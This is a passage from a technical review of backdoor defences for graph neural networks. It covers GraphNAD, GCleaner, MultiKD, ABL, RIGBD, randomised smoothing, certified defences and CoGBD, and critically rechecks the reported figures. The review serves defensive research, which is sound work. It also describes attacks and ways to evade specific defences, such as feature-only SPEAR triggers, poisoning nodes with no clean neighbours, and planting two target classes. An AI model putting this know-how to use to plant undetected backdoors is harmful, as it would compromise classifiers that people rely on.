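It's not obvious why this works. The teacher is a backdoored model that has been lightly fine-tuned, and the table above shows that fine-tuning a GIN on 5% of the data leaves an ASR of 42%. A student that imitated such a teacher perfectly would copy its backdoor. The proposed explanation is that attention amplifies the small differences between the two models, which makes the idle backdoor neurons stand out. This explains why the student changes, but not why it ends up so much cleaner than its teacher probably is.

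### GraphNAD's results

The main tests cover three attacks on four datasets: PROTEINS, AIDS, COLLAB (5,000 networks of researchers and their collaborators, labelled by field of physics) and Fingerprint (1,661 fingerprints converted to graphs). The repair uses 3% of each dataset as clean data.

| Dataset | ASR, SBA | ASR, GTA | ASR, Motif-Backdoor | Accuracy, GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 96.34% → 1.47% | 95.52% → 1.49% | 42.68% → 1.47% | 73.25% → 72.61% |
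| COLLAB | 77.49% → 0.74% | 92.36% → 0.49% | 81.46% → 0.49% | 80.43% → 77.57% |
| AIDS | 80.86% → 0.62% | 100.00% → 0.62% | 77.50% → 0.63% | 99.25% → 99.29% |
| Fingerprint | 91.67% → 0.79% | 99.13% → 3.48% | 100.00% → 1.03% | 60.26% → 58.97% |

ASR was below 5% in every case, as claimed. The largest loss of accuracy was 5.7 points, for Motif-Backdoor on COLLAB, slightly more than the stated limit of five. In further tests, ASR stayed below 7% on all four architectures tested, and below 10% when the defender had only 1% of the data, which is about 11 graphs for PROTEINS.

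As with OD and DShield, some of these ASRs are lower than ordinary error would produce, since the repaired classifier gets more than a quarter of PROTEINS graphs wrong and there are only two classes. The repaired model has probably become biased against predicting the target class, at least on graphs that contain a trigger.

GraphNAD's main tests may also have used more clean data than the reported 3% of the dataset. Each accuracy should be a whole number of correct graphs divided by the size of the test set. AIDS has 400 test graphs. Setting aside 3% of the dataset for the repair leaves 340, and setting aside 6% leaves 280. GraphNAD's accuracies of 99.29% and 98.93% on AIDS are 278 and 277 graphs out of 280, and no whole number out of 340 gives either. The results on the other three datasets also fit a 6% set-aside. The other 3% may have been a validation set that the repair never used.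 If the repair did use it, the reported figure should be 6%.

The ablation, which appears to use AIDS, has the same problem. ASR was 38.66% with neither of the two distillation losses, 10.31% with the layer relations alone, 3.61% with attention alone and 0.62% with both. Accuracy was about 90% in the first three cases and 97.50% in the last. However, the first three accuracies fit a test set of 340 graphs and the last fits one of 280, so the complete method may have had twice as much clean data, which would weaken the evidence for combining the losses.

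Zhang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, a version of GTA that trains its triggers to keep the backdoored model's attention close to a clean model's. GraphNAD lowered its ASR to between 0% and 7.86%. Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, though they describe the loss as minimal. These accuracies are consistent with test sets for which only 3% of the data was set aside, so they may better indicate how GraphNAD performs with 3%.

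A defender might not have any clean samples from the original dataset. To simulate this, the group repaired models trained on AIDS using two public sets of chemical compounds, NCI1 and NCI109:

| Substitute data | Attack | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | SBA | 18.04% | 95.59% |
| NCI1 | GTA | 0.52% | 90.88% |
| NCI1 | Motif-Backdoor | 0.52% | 82.06% |
| NCI109 | SBA | 8.24% | 88.82% |
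| NCI109 | GTA | 0.00% | 81.76% |
| NCI109 | Motif-Backdoor | 1.04% | 81.18% |

The paper summarizes the ASR after repair with substitute data as about 10%, and its introduction says below 10%. The 18.04% result contradicts both. Accuracy is a bigger worry, because three of the six repaired models were barely more accurate than the 80% a model would reach on AIDS by always predicting the larger class.

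### GCleaner reconstructs the trigger first

If clean data doesn't activate the backdoor's neurons, a defender can look for an input that does. GCleaner, an earlier method from the same group at Yangzhou University, reconstructs a trigger from the model and trains the model to ignore it. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents GCleaner as the first backdoor mitigation method for GNNs.

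It builds on the finding that a trigger makes a backdoored model produce similar outputs for very different graphs. Under the GTA attack, adding triggers raised the average cosine similarity between the model's outputs for different inputs from 0.47 to 0.79. Under SBA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.87, compared with only 0.37 to 0.42 in a clean model.

GCleaner therefore searches for a pattern that has this effect on every graph. GNNExplainer picks out the least important nodes of each clean graph, and a small neural network replaces them with candidate trigger nodes, generating both features and edges. The network trains on

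$$\min \sum_{p,q} \max\left(0,\; T - \cos\left(F(G'_p), F(G'_q)\right)\right)$$

where $G'_p$ and $G'_q$ are two clean graphs with the candidate trigger inserted and $T$ is a similarity threshold. (The published formula has a sign the wrong way round and would push the outputs apart, but the description leaves no doubt about the aim.) The search doesn't need to know the target class, and it puts the candidate on unimportant nodes so that only a powerful pattern can take over the prediction.

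The second stage also uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a frozen teacher. Its main loss is

$$\left\|F_S(G') - F_S(G)\right\|_2^2 + \left\|F_S(G) - F_T(G)\right\|_2^2$$

The first term trains the student to give the same output with and without the recovered trigger. The second keeps its output on clean graphs close to the teacher's. The third compares heat maps of the nodes the student relies on, with and without the trigger. The group calls this method unlearning, though none of the terms directly lowers the student's confidence in the target class.

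The first term alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of SBA on the AIDS dataset from 95.84% to 9.74%, but it also lowered accuracy from 97.14% to 79.12%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 92.41% and ASR to 13.01%. With all three terms, ASR was 6.64% and accuracy was 95.37%.

GCleaner used 3% clean data by default. Across four attacks on Bitcoin, COLLAB, AIDS and Fingerprint, ASR after repair was at most 6.88%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points. With 1% clean data (12 graphs for Bitcoin, 20 for AIDS), ASR stayed below 10%. With NCI1 or COLLAB as substitute data for AIDS, ASR was between 9% and 13%, and accuracy was between 88% and 93%. GCleaner's results with substitute data therefore vary less than GraphNAD's.

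It's less certain that GCleaner finds the real trigger. The recovered patterns fooled the backdoored AIDS models 80% to 100% of the time, but an adversarial pattern unrelated to the backdoor can do the same. Resemblance to the real trigger also doesn't predict a successful repair. When Zhang and colleagues put the candidate on random nodes instead of unimportant ones, the recovered GTA trigger affected the model's features more like the original did (a similarity of 0.81 instead of 0.62), but the repair worked less well, leaving an ASR of 17.54% instead of 2.04%. They concede that the search amounts to finding a universal perturbation, and the repair to making the model robust to it.

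The defender also has to guess the trigger's size. When the recovered trigger had only one node, SBA still had an attack success rate of 23.13% on AIDS, while the largest size setting lowered accuracy to 80.64%.

Repairing a model can be useful even when the training data is available, because filtering that data may not keep the backdoor out. The paper compares two filters on the AIDS training set, XGBD and Jiang and Li's explainability score. When a model was trained on the graphs that remained, GTA still had an ASR of 32.28% after filtering with XGBD and 52.04% after filtering with the explainability score. A few missed graphs were evidently enough to plant the backdoor again.

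### MultiKD borrows other people's clean data

In federated learning, each participant (client) trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a server, which averages the models and sends the average back. Like someone who downloaded a model, the server has no access to the training data. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in its own model, which averaging can then spread to the other clients.

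*MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies GraphNAD's approach on the server. In every round, the averaged model is the student and the clients' models are the teachers. The student learns to match the average teacher's attention and the similarity between its layers. MultiKD drops the degree factor from GraphNAD's attention formula.

Some of the teachers in MultiKD may be backdoored. The paper argues that this does little harm, because backdoored models behave normally on clean graphs. For the same reason, these teachers can't teach the student to drop the backdoor. Removing it depends on honest clients, each of which has trained on a full set of clean graphs. MultiKD therefore relies on much more clean data than the server holds.

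The server holds 5% of "the clean data in the test set". On PROTEINS, that would be 11 graphs if the phrase refers to the test split and 56 if it refers to the whole dataset.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on four datasets, using ten clients and choosing five in each round. In the abstract, they claim an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% or less. Only the random subgraph trigger on NCI1 exceeded that in these tests, at 8.60%. UGBA's ASR fell from 73.88% to 0.12% on PROTEINS and from 98.86% to 7.95% on DD. When the clients' data instead differed, as they usually would in practice, the random trigger's ASR was 9.69%, and the repair lowered accuracy under UGBA by six percentage points.

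### Anti-backdoor learning needs no clean set

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is the usual baseline in these papers, although it addresses a different problem, in which the defender has the poisoned training data and no clean set. DShield questions ABL's central assumption that a model learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) describes a training method with two phases. The first phase holds each training sample's loss near a threshold $\gamma$ by raising the loss whenever it drops below $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a sample with a loss of 0.9 trains normally, while a sample at 0.3 has its loss increased. Poisoned samples are so easy to learn that they tend to end up below the threshold anyway, so the defender sets aside the samples with the lowest losses. In the second phase, the model trains normally on the remaining samples and raises its loss on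 the small set that was set aside. XGBD's training step is a variation on the first phase.

The second phase can raise the loss without limit. If the small set contains clean graphs, the model also learns to get those and similar graphs wrong.

In the GraphNAD experiments, ABL lowered GTA's ASR on PROTEINS from 95.52% to 5.00%, but accuracy fell from 73.25% to 61.05%. The two accuracies are consistent with test sets of different sizes (157 and 190 graphs), so the size of the drop is approximate. According to the paper, the target was the smaller of the two classes. A model that always predicted the larger class would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of 59.6%, which is close to ABL's result. On COLLAB, ABL lowered ASR to 2.71%, and accuracy fell by 18 points.

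The group's two papers report conflicting results for ABL. For GTA on AIDS, the GCleaner paper reports an ASR of 55.10% and an accuracy of 95.00% after ABL, while the GraphNAD paper reports 9.88% and 82.50%. Both used a GIN, with 5% of the training graphs poisoned and a trigger covering 20% of the average graph. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues said that ABL fails on graphs because models don't learn graph triggers especially fast. In the later paper, they said that it removes the backdoor effectively but destroys useful features. The results may differ because they ran ABL's second phase more aggressively in the later paper. Whatever the reason, a single ABL figure from either paper is weak evidence of how well the method works.

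### Which triggers these repairs have faced

GraphNAD requires almost no assumptions about what a trigger looks like, only that the backdoor cause a difference, visible on clean graphs, between the original model and its fine-tuned copy. GCleaner relies on one pattern being able to substitute for all the attacker's triggers. It still stopped GTA, whose triggers vary from graph to graph, presumably because they all push the model towards the same output. An attack like BadImplant, with several triggers that lead to different classes, would be a harder test, since the search could find only one of them and leave the others in place.

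An attacker could also train the model to respond differently to each graph that contains the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on AIDS, the attack couldn't keep both high ASR and high accuracy, because graphs pushed apart also move away from the target class. They admit that GCleaner can't fully remove such a backdoor.

None of the three repairs has been tested against DPGBA or any other attack with in-distribution triggers. MultiKD was tested against UGBA, whose triggers resemble the nodes around them, but GraphNAD and GCleaner were not. It is unclear whether the repairs would work against in-distribution triggers. Trigger nodes that look typical probably activate the same neurons as clean nodes, so clean data would activate those neurons during the repair. But the same neurons also process clean inputs, which makes it harder to change what they do without losing accuracy.

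The tests also omit triggers that change only node features. GTA changes both node features and edges, and GCleaner's tests include the subgraph-insertion version of an attack from *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*.

All the tests used graph classification. Zhang and colleagues say that GraphNAD also defends node classification, but they list this as an open problem in their limitations and report no experiment on it. GCleaner would need a redesign to handle feature triggers on single nodes, because it places its candidate trigger on the least important nodes of a graph, not on the node being classified.

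## Finding poisoned nodes by dropping edges

A defender who has the poisoned training graph can look for triggers by their effect on the model's predictions. A trigger influences the node it is attached to through an edge, so if the defender deletes that edge, a backdoored model should stop predicting the target class for that node, even when the trigger node's features look ordinary. RIGBD, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, uses this idea to detect poisoned nodes.

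### From single edges to random dropping

The simplest version deletes one edge at a time and records how much each prediction changes. In a test on OGB-arxiv with 565 nodes poisoned by the DPGBA attack, deleting a trigger's edge changed the prediction much more than deleting a clean edge. DPGBA comes from *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* and uses triggers that can get past outlier detectors.

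This version fails when two edges link the trigger to the node, because the remaining edge still carries the trigger's influence. With two edges on OGB-arxiv, most trigger edges were indistinguishable from clean ones. Checking every edge separately is also slow. It took 42.56 seconds on that graph, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of the random version that RIGBD uses:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
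2. Delete each edge independently with probability $\beta$ and compute the predictions again. Repeat this $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time.
3. Give each labelled node a score for how much its predictions moved.
4. Infer the target class and a list of suspects from the scores.
5. Train a new classifier that unlearns the target class on the suspects.

The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$. The score is

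$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\left(p_i, p_i^k\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph and $p_i^k$ is the same vector in round $k$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p,q) = \sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when the two vectors are equal and grows as they move apart. The paper calls $s(i)$ the prediction variance.

Suppose the model predicts (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for a poisoned node and (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) once the trigger is gone. The divergence is 2.1, so ten rounds without the trigger add up to about 21. A clean node whose prediction moves from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.75, 0.18, 0.07) has a divergence of only 0.007 per round, or 0.15 over all 20 rounds.

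### How often the trigger disappears

Random dropping removes a single trigger edge in $K\beta$ rounds on average, which is 10 out of 20. If two edges link the trigger to the node, it removes both in a quarter of the rounds, or five on average. This is why random dropping still works where deleting single edges fails. The attacks in these experiments have three trigger nodes each. If all three were linked to the poisoned node, their edges to it would be dropped together in an eighth of the rounds on average, and there would be a 93% chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds.

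An attacker could make poisoned nodes harder to detect by using more trigger nodes. With five links to the trigger, all five are dropped together in an average of only 0.6 rounds, and about 53% of poisoned nodes would never lose the whole trigger in any round. The defender could bring the average back up to 3.4 rounds by raising $\beta$ to 0.7.

These figures are slightly too high because RIGBD restores a node's neighbours if the node loses all of them in a round. A trigger with one edge to a node that has $d$ clean neighbours is therefore missing with probability $\beta(1-\beta^d)$. Out of 20 rounds, the trigger is missing in 9.4 on average if the node has four clean neighbours, five if it has one, and zero if it has none. An attacker could probably evade RIGBD by poisoning only nodes with no clean neighbours, a case Zhang and colleagues don't discuss.

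### Why the detector leaves out self-loops

A GCN normally includes each node in its own average, as though an edge (a self-loop) linked the node to itself. RIGBD's detector leaves this out:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2} A \tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ contains the node representations at layer $l$, $A$ is the matrix of edges without self-loops, and $\tilde D$ contains the node degrees.

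With self-loops, dropping edges would change the predictions of clean nodes too. In a plain average, a Cora node with four neighbours has a weight of one fifth in its own representation. If it loses two neighbours, its weight rises to one third, and the prediction shifts towards the node's own features. Without the self-loop, the two remaining neighbours share the full weight. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that without self-loops the expected result of one layer stays the same at any drop rate.

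This doesn't guarantee a low score, because divergences are never negative. Two rounds that move a prediction in opposite directions both add to the score. The paper therefore has another theorem, which bounds how far a clean node's representation $h_i^k$ can be from its expected value in a single round:

$$P\left(\left\|h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\right\|_2 \ge t\right) \le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{d_k t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

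$M$ is the number of features, $B$ their largest value, $\rho$ the largest singular value of the weight matrix and $d_k$ the number of neighbours left. The bound is uninformative on Cora. Its 1,443 features are all 0 or 1, so the distance can't exceed $\rho\sqrt{1443}$. Even at that maximum, the right-hand side is above 1 unless the node has at least 16 neighbours left, and an average Cora node has only four before any edges are dropped.

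The measurements are better evidence. Under the UGBA attack, with ten rounds of edge dropping, clean Cora nodes with one to three neighbours had average scores between 0.51 and 0.66, compared with 12.70 for poisoned nodes. The gap was smaller on Texas, a graph where linked nodes often belong to different classes: clean nodes with two neighbours scored 1.48 and poisoned nodes scored 4.10.

The equation has another consequence, which the paper doesn't mention. In a two-layer network without self-loops, information travels exactly two steps, so a node receives its own features and those of its neighbours' neighbours, but not those of its direct neighbours. The detector would therefore be unable to pick up the features of a lone trigger node. Yet in tests with one-node triggers, RIGBD found between 84% and 99% of the poisoned nodes. Either the code differs from the published equation, or the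 detector responds to something other than the trigger's features.

### From scores to suspects

RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It then goes down the list until it finds two consecutive nodes whose labels differ from the target class. The score of the first of these two is the threshold, and RIGBD flags every node with a higher score as possibly poisoned.

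Suppose the labels at the top of the list are target, target, other, target, other, other. The threshold is the fifth node's score, and the first four nodes are suspects, including the third, which has a different label. Unlike OD and MAD, this method doesn't require the defender to guess how many nodes the attacker poisoned.

On a clean graph, the highest-scoring nodes come from various classes, so the rule usually stops after a few nodes. When trained on clean versions of six graphs, RIGBD was at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary GCN.

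The same rule tends to miss poisoned nodes rather than flag clean ones, since two clean nodes with unusually high scores are enough to end the search. The detector's recall and precision were:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 91.2% / 94.0% | 82.0% / 90.5% | 69.5% / 98.1% | 84.9% / 90.3% |
| UGBA | 96.8% / 100% | 88.7% / 96.6% | 98.6% / 97.2% | 95.6% / 96.3% |
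| DPGBA | 100% / 100% | 85.0% / 91.0% | 97.9% / 100% | 90.5% / 93.9% |

The paper says that recall is always above 80%, which the Flickr result for GTA contradicts.

An attacker could exploit the stopping rule by planting two backdoors with different target classes. If both work equally well, their poisoned nodes will be mixed at the top of the list. RIGBD will choose one class and stop at the first two consecutive nodes from the other, which happens after about five suspects on average. It would then unlearn one backdoor from a few examples and leave the other in place. The published experiments all use a single target class.

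### Why deleting the suspects is not enough

Even if the detector found every poisoned node, deleting them would not fully stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on clean data and then attached DPGBA triggers to the test nodes. On Cora, the model put 34.72% of these nodes in the target class, compared with 14.29% for random guessing among seven classes. On OGB-arxiv, the rate was 5.4%, compared with 2.5% by chance.

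The proposed explanation is that DPGBA's triggers can imitate the usual neighbours of target-class nodes. A GNN is supposed to use such neighbours as evidence of a node's class, so even a clean model responds to the triggers.

The SBA paper's comparison of a clean model with and without triggers is more informative than the rough baseline of chance. Besides the Bitcoin result given earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that triggers raised the share of graphs the clean model assigned to the target class from 19% to 24% on Twitter and from 25% to 52% on COLLAB. SBA's random triggers just make the classifier less accurate, without imitating anything. On COLLAB, its mistakes tend to fall into the largest class, which was also the target.

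RIGBD therefore keeps the suspects in the training set and reverses their effect. The new classifier $f$ minimises

$$\sum_{v\in \mathcal{V}_s}\log f(v)_{y_t} + \sum_{v\in \mathcal{V}_L\setminus \mathcal{V}_s}\ell(f(v),y_v)$$

where $\mathcal{V}_s$ is the set of suspects, $\mathcal{V}_L$ the set of labelled nodes, and $f(v)_{y_t}$ the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $y_t$. The second sum is the ordinary loss on all other labelled nodes. The first sum falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the target class on the suspects. For one suspect, $\log f(v)_{y_t}$ is −0.02 at a probability of 0.98 and −4.6 at 0.01. The loss doesn't say which class is right, only that the target class is wrong.

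This is the same operation as the second phase of ABL, and it also has no lower limit. But ABL applies it to the samples with the lowest losses, while RIGBD applies it to those whose predictions depend on a few edges.

### Unlearning from a fraction of the poisoned nodes

Zhang and colleagues tested a deliberately weak detector against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, dropping only 10% of the edges in each of two rounds. It found about 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Deleting those nodes and training normally left an ASR of around 80%, but unlearning on them left an ASR of 1.86%.

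Most of that 80% must come from poisoned nodes that the detector missed, because a clean model responds to DPGBA's triggers only 5.4% of the time on this graph. On Cora, the clean model's response is the bigger concern, because the detector found every DPGBA node under the normal settings.

At these settings, which poisoned nodes the detector found depended mainly on which edges were randomly dropped. A single trigger edge has a 19% chance of being dropped in at least one of two rounds ($1 - 0.9^2$), so a recall of 17.4% is almost as high as it could be. It therefore seems unlikely that unlearning works so well because the detector finds the most effective triggers first, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

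A better explanation may be that the triggers are alike, as Liu and colleagues found when they built SimGuard. If so, what the classifier unlearns on one trigger applies to the rest. Another puzzle is that the detector found about 98 of the 565 poisoned nodes, and the other 467 stayed in the training set, labeled with the target class. If each node counted equally, as in the published loss, the missed nodes should have strengthened the backdoor more than the suspects weakened it.

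The implementation may explain how 98 suspects could outweigh 467 missed nodes. Standard software averages a loss over the nodes by default. If the code averages the two sums separately and a tenth of the training nodes have labels, each suspect counts more than a hundred times as much as an ordinary node. A clean node on the suspect list would then also do much more harm.

### RIGBD's results on attached triggers

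With the default settings, RIGBD reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to 0.34% or less on all six graphs. Clean accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than an undefended GCN's. Replacing the final GCN with a GAT or GraphSAGE (another common GNN) made little difference.

The number of poisoned nodes didn't matter much either. When Zhang and colleagues varied it from 10 to 160 on Cora, DPGBA's ASR after the defence never exceeded 0.10%. With 240 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, the detector found only 66% of them, but the ASR was still 0.01%.

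As with OD and DShield, these rates are lower than they would be if the defense only removed the backdoor, because some of the test nodes probably belong to the target class and would still be classified that way. The new classifier may never predict the target class for a node with a trigger, even when that class is correct.

This could make a different attack possible. If the target class is "legitimate user", attaching trigger nodes to a real user's account might make the defended model classify that user as fake. Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is measured only on nodes without triggers.

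The paper doesn't include an adaptive attack. Its ablation confirms that random dropping is needed when a trigger has two edges. Deleting the suspects found by random dropping then left the ASR almost 40 points lower than deleting those found by dropping one edge at a time. When the trigger had one edge, the two methods worked about equally well.

### Triggers that no edge carries

RIGBD assumes that deleting edges can separate a node from its trigger. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on node classification that breaks this assumption by writing the trigger into a few of the poisoned node's own features and leaving every edge unchanged.

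The attacker may change 2% of the features or five of them, whichever is more. That allows about 28 of the 1,443 features on Cora, 10 of 500 on Pubmed and 5 of 128 on OGB-arxiv. SPEAR picks the features that matter most to a clean classifier's predictions across the whole graph, and a small neural network chooses the new values for each node. Ding and colleagues report that the attack still works well on OGB-arxiv when it changes only one feature.

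The poisoned node keeps these features no matter how many edges RIGBD drops. In the detector's two-layer network, which has no self-loops, the features travel to each neighbour and back to the node. The trigger therefore remains active as long as the node has at least one edge, which RIGBD's restoration rule guarantees.

Two groups have tested RIGBD against SPEAR. The first pair of results below comes from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, the May 2026 paper that presents the CoGBD defence, and the second pair comes from Ding and colleagues. All values are ASRs.

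| Dataset | CoGBD paper: no defence | CoGBD paper: RIGBD | SPEAR paper: no defence | SPEAR paper: RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.27% | 62.28% | 98.85% | 91.56% |
| Pubmed | 92.84% | 89.95% | 95.03% | 95.33% |
| Flickr | 100.00% | 99.99% | not tested | not tested |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.56% | 96.61% | 96.95% | 96.20% |

RIGBD made almost no difference on datasets other than Cora. The CoGBD paper also measured how predictions changed when single edges around each node were deleted. Under the SPEAR attack, predictions changed no more for poisoned nodes than for clean ones.

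The two Cora results differ widely, and the CoGBD experiments poisoned more nodes (40, compared with less than 1% of the training data in the SPEAR paper). A larger attack ought to be harder to stop, but with 40 false labels among a few hundred, the node at the top of RIGBD's list is also more likely to have the target label by chance. In some runs, RIGBD may therefore have chosen the right class and unlearned part of the backdoor, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

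A defender would not notice that RIGBD had failed, because it treats a graph poisoned by SPEAR much like a clean one. Clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv was 66.63% with the defence and 66.90% without it.

Zhang and colleagues excluded such attacks because of the argument about fake accounts described earlier. Their example is *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, which found that triggers made from a node's largest feature values worked better than those made from random or small ones. SPEAR partly addresses the objection by letting the attacker rule out features that can't realistically be changed. In a financial network, for example, editing a credit record would probably raise an alarm, but other attributes may be easier to alter.

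Feature triggers also exist for graph classification. The attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* sets chosen features of a few nodes to a common value and changes no edges. The paper argues that changing the structure among three or four nodes has too little effect in a graph with hundreds or thousands of nodes. Dropping edges would also leave this trigger's features in place.

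### Randomised smoothing drops edges and takes a vote

Randomised smoothing also deletes edges at random, but it does so at test time and doesn't look for poisoned nodes. The randomised subsampling in the SBA paper, described earlier, is one version of it. RIGBD uses disagreement between thinned copies of the graph to find the poisoned nodes, whereas smoothing takes the majority prediction, which should override the copies in which the trigger survived. The defender has to repeat the smoothing for every new prediction.

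In the RIGBD experiments, a higher drop rate lowered both ASR and accuracy. For DPGBA on Cora, dropping 70% of edges left an ASR of 40.96% and an accuracy of 68.52%, while dropping 80% left an ASR of 35.79% and an accuracy of 66.30%. The undefended GCN had an accuracy of 83.34%. On Pubmed, there was almost no loss of accuracy.

The OGB-arxiv results suggest that voting contributed little. Across the three attacks, ASR was 30–33% at a drop rate of 70% and 23–26% at a drop rate of 80%. A single trigger edge survives in 30% of copies at the first rate and 20% at the second, so classifying one random copy would give similar ASRs. A vote over many copies should give a lower ASR, because a clear minority of them contain the trigger. Perhaps the other copies had lost so many edges that their votes were split among OGB-arxiv's 40 classes, or the test may not have taken a full vote.

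The classifier also has to be trained on thinned graphs. In the SBA paper's tests on Twitter, a backdoored model trained on full graphs had an accuracy of 43% under smoothing and an ASR of 97%. Training on thinned graphs raised accuracy to 69% and lowered ASR to 35%.

Smoothing fails against SPEAR for the same reason RIGBD does. Every copy contains the altered features, so no majority of copies is free of the trigger. The CoGBD paper reports attack success rates between 83.31% and 96.78% on its four graphs.

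### What certified defences guarantee

Smoothing has an advantage over RIGBD because it can come with a proof. A certified defence guarantees that no trigger within an assumed size limit can change the prediction, regardless of how the trigger looks or how the attacker made it.

The certificate in the SBA paper is for graph classification. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and subsampling keeps $z$ of them unchanged in each copy. If a trigger changes $R$ pairs, the share of copies that contain none of the changes is

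$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

The trigger can't affect these copies, so at worst it changes the votes of all the others. If the winning class had a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps at least $p - (1-q)$. That is still a majority if $q > 1.5 - p$, which is the condition in the paper. The defender must estimate $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes, or 1,953 pairs of nodes. Suppose each copy keeps 10% of these pairs and the vote is nearly unanimous. A trigger of four nodes changes at most six pairs and leaves 53% of the copies untouched, so the certificate covers it. A trigger of five nodes can change ten pairs and leaves only 35% untouched, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

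SBA's default trigger on Twitter has 13 nodes and can change 78 node pairs. To certify against it, the defender could keep at most 16 of the 1,953 pairs in each copy, even with a unanimous vote. About half the pairs in these graphs have an edge, so a typical copy would have around eight edges for 63 nodes. A classifier is unlikely to stay accurate with so few edges.

The guarantee is also only that adding the trigger to a test graph won't change the prediction, which may still be wrong. The poisoned training data may already have made the model worse on clean graphs, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. It doesn't cover feature triggers either, because it counts only changes to edges.

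*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* offers a broader certificate, also for graph classification. It limits the total number of changed nodes and edges, but the attacker may alter a changed node's features in any way. A feature trigger on three nodes would count as three changes, however extreme the new values.

This defence splits a test graph into 30 subgraphs and takes a vote. Suppose the vote is 22 to 8 and each change can affect only one subgraph. Six changes could at worst narrow the vote to 16 to 14, so the prediction is safe. A seventh could produce a tie. The paper proves its bound is tight, meaning nobody can certify a larger trigger without knowing more about the classifier.

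The same paper has a test for graphs that already contain a trigger. It compares the votes for the target class with those for the strongest other class to separate graphs that provably evade the defence from those that provably receive another label. The test is useful for measuring the defence, but it requires the target class, which a defender usually doesn't know.

Neither certificate applies directly to SPEAR, which attacks node classification and alters the node being classified. A vote protects against a change only if the change is absent from many voters' inputs, and every voter would normally need that node's features. The defender would have to remove some of the features from each voter's input as well, which would lower accuracy further. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) addresses the related problem of proving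 robustness when the training data is poisoned.

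## Finding nodes whose features disagree with their neighbours

RIGBD misses SPEAR because no edge carries SPEAR's trigger. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* therefore checks whether a node's features agree with those of its neighbours, since attached triggers and feature triggers might both disturb that agreement. An attached trigger adds an unusual neighbour, and a feature trigger changes the node's own features. The paper's method, CoGBD (consistency-guided graph backdoor defence), flags nodes whose features disagree with their neighbours' and then unlearns those nodes' labels. The paper calls CoGBD the first universal graph backdoor defence, but Yu and colleagues had tested DShield on both kinds of trigger more than a year earlier. The CoGBD experiments do not include DShield.

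### Feature-based homophily

Prune measures similarity one edge at a time. CoGBD compares a node with all its neighbours at once, using a quantity called feature-based homophily:

$$\mathcal{H}_{feat}(v) = \text{sim}\left(x_v,\; \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

AGGR combines the neighbours' features, for instance by averaging them, and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity.

Suppose a node has features (1, 1, 0) and its four neighbours' features average (0.8, 0.6, 0.2), so its homophily is 0.97. A feature trigger that sets the node's third feature to 5 lowers this to 0.45. If the attacker instead attaches a trigger node with features (0, 0, 5), the neighbours' average becomes (0.64, 0.48, 1.16) and the homophily falls to 0.56.

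### What the theorem assumes

The paper's theorem states that for any effective backdoor attack, backdoored nodes have lower expected homophily than clean ones. An attack counts as effective if the trigger shifts a node's representation in a direction that raises the score of the target class. The proof, in the appendix, uses a linear network, takes the average as AGGR and the inner product as sim, and makes four assumptions:

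- The average homophily of clean nodes is at least the average over the whole graph.
- The average features of a poisoned node's neighbours point away from the direction that raises the target-class score.
- Whatever else a feature trigger changes doesn't make the node more like its neighbours.
- Attaching a trigger lowers the poisoned node's homophily by some positive margin.

The first assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. If every node is either clean or backdoored, the graph's average lies between the averages of the two groups, so the clean average can be at least as high as the graph's only if the backdoored average is no higher than the clean one. The fourth assumption states the conclusion for attached triggers.

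An attacker who expects the defender to use CoGBD has an incentive to make poisoned nodes resemble their neighbours, but the third relies on the argument that a rational attacker has no such incentive.

The choice of inner product also matters because the feature trigger in the example above lowers cosine similarity but raises the inner product from 1.4 to 2.4. On Cora, where the original features are all 0 or 1, a trigger that only adds positive values cannot lower the inner product. The second and third assumptions rule out such triggers.

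So the proof assumes what it claims about "any effective attack". The case for CoGBD has to rest on measurements, which use cosine similarity.

### The measured gaps

The average feature-based homophily was:

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (attached triggers) | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
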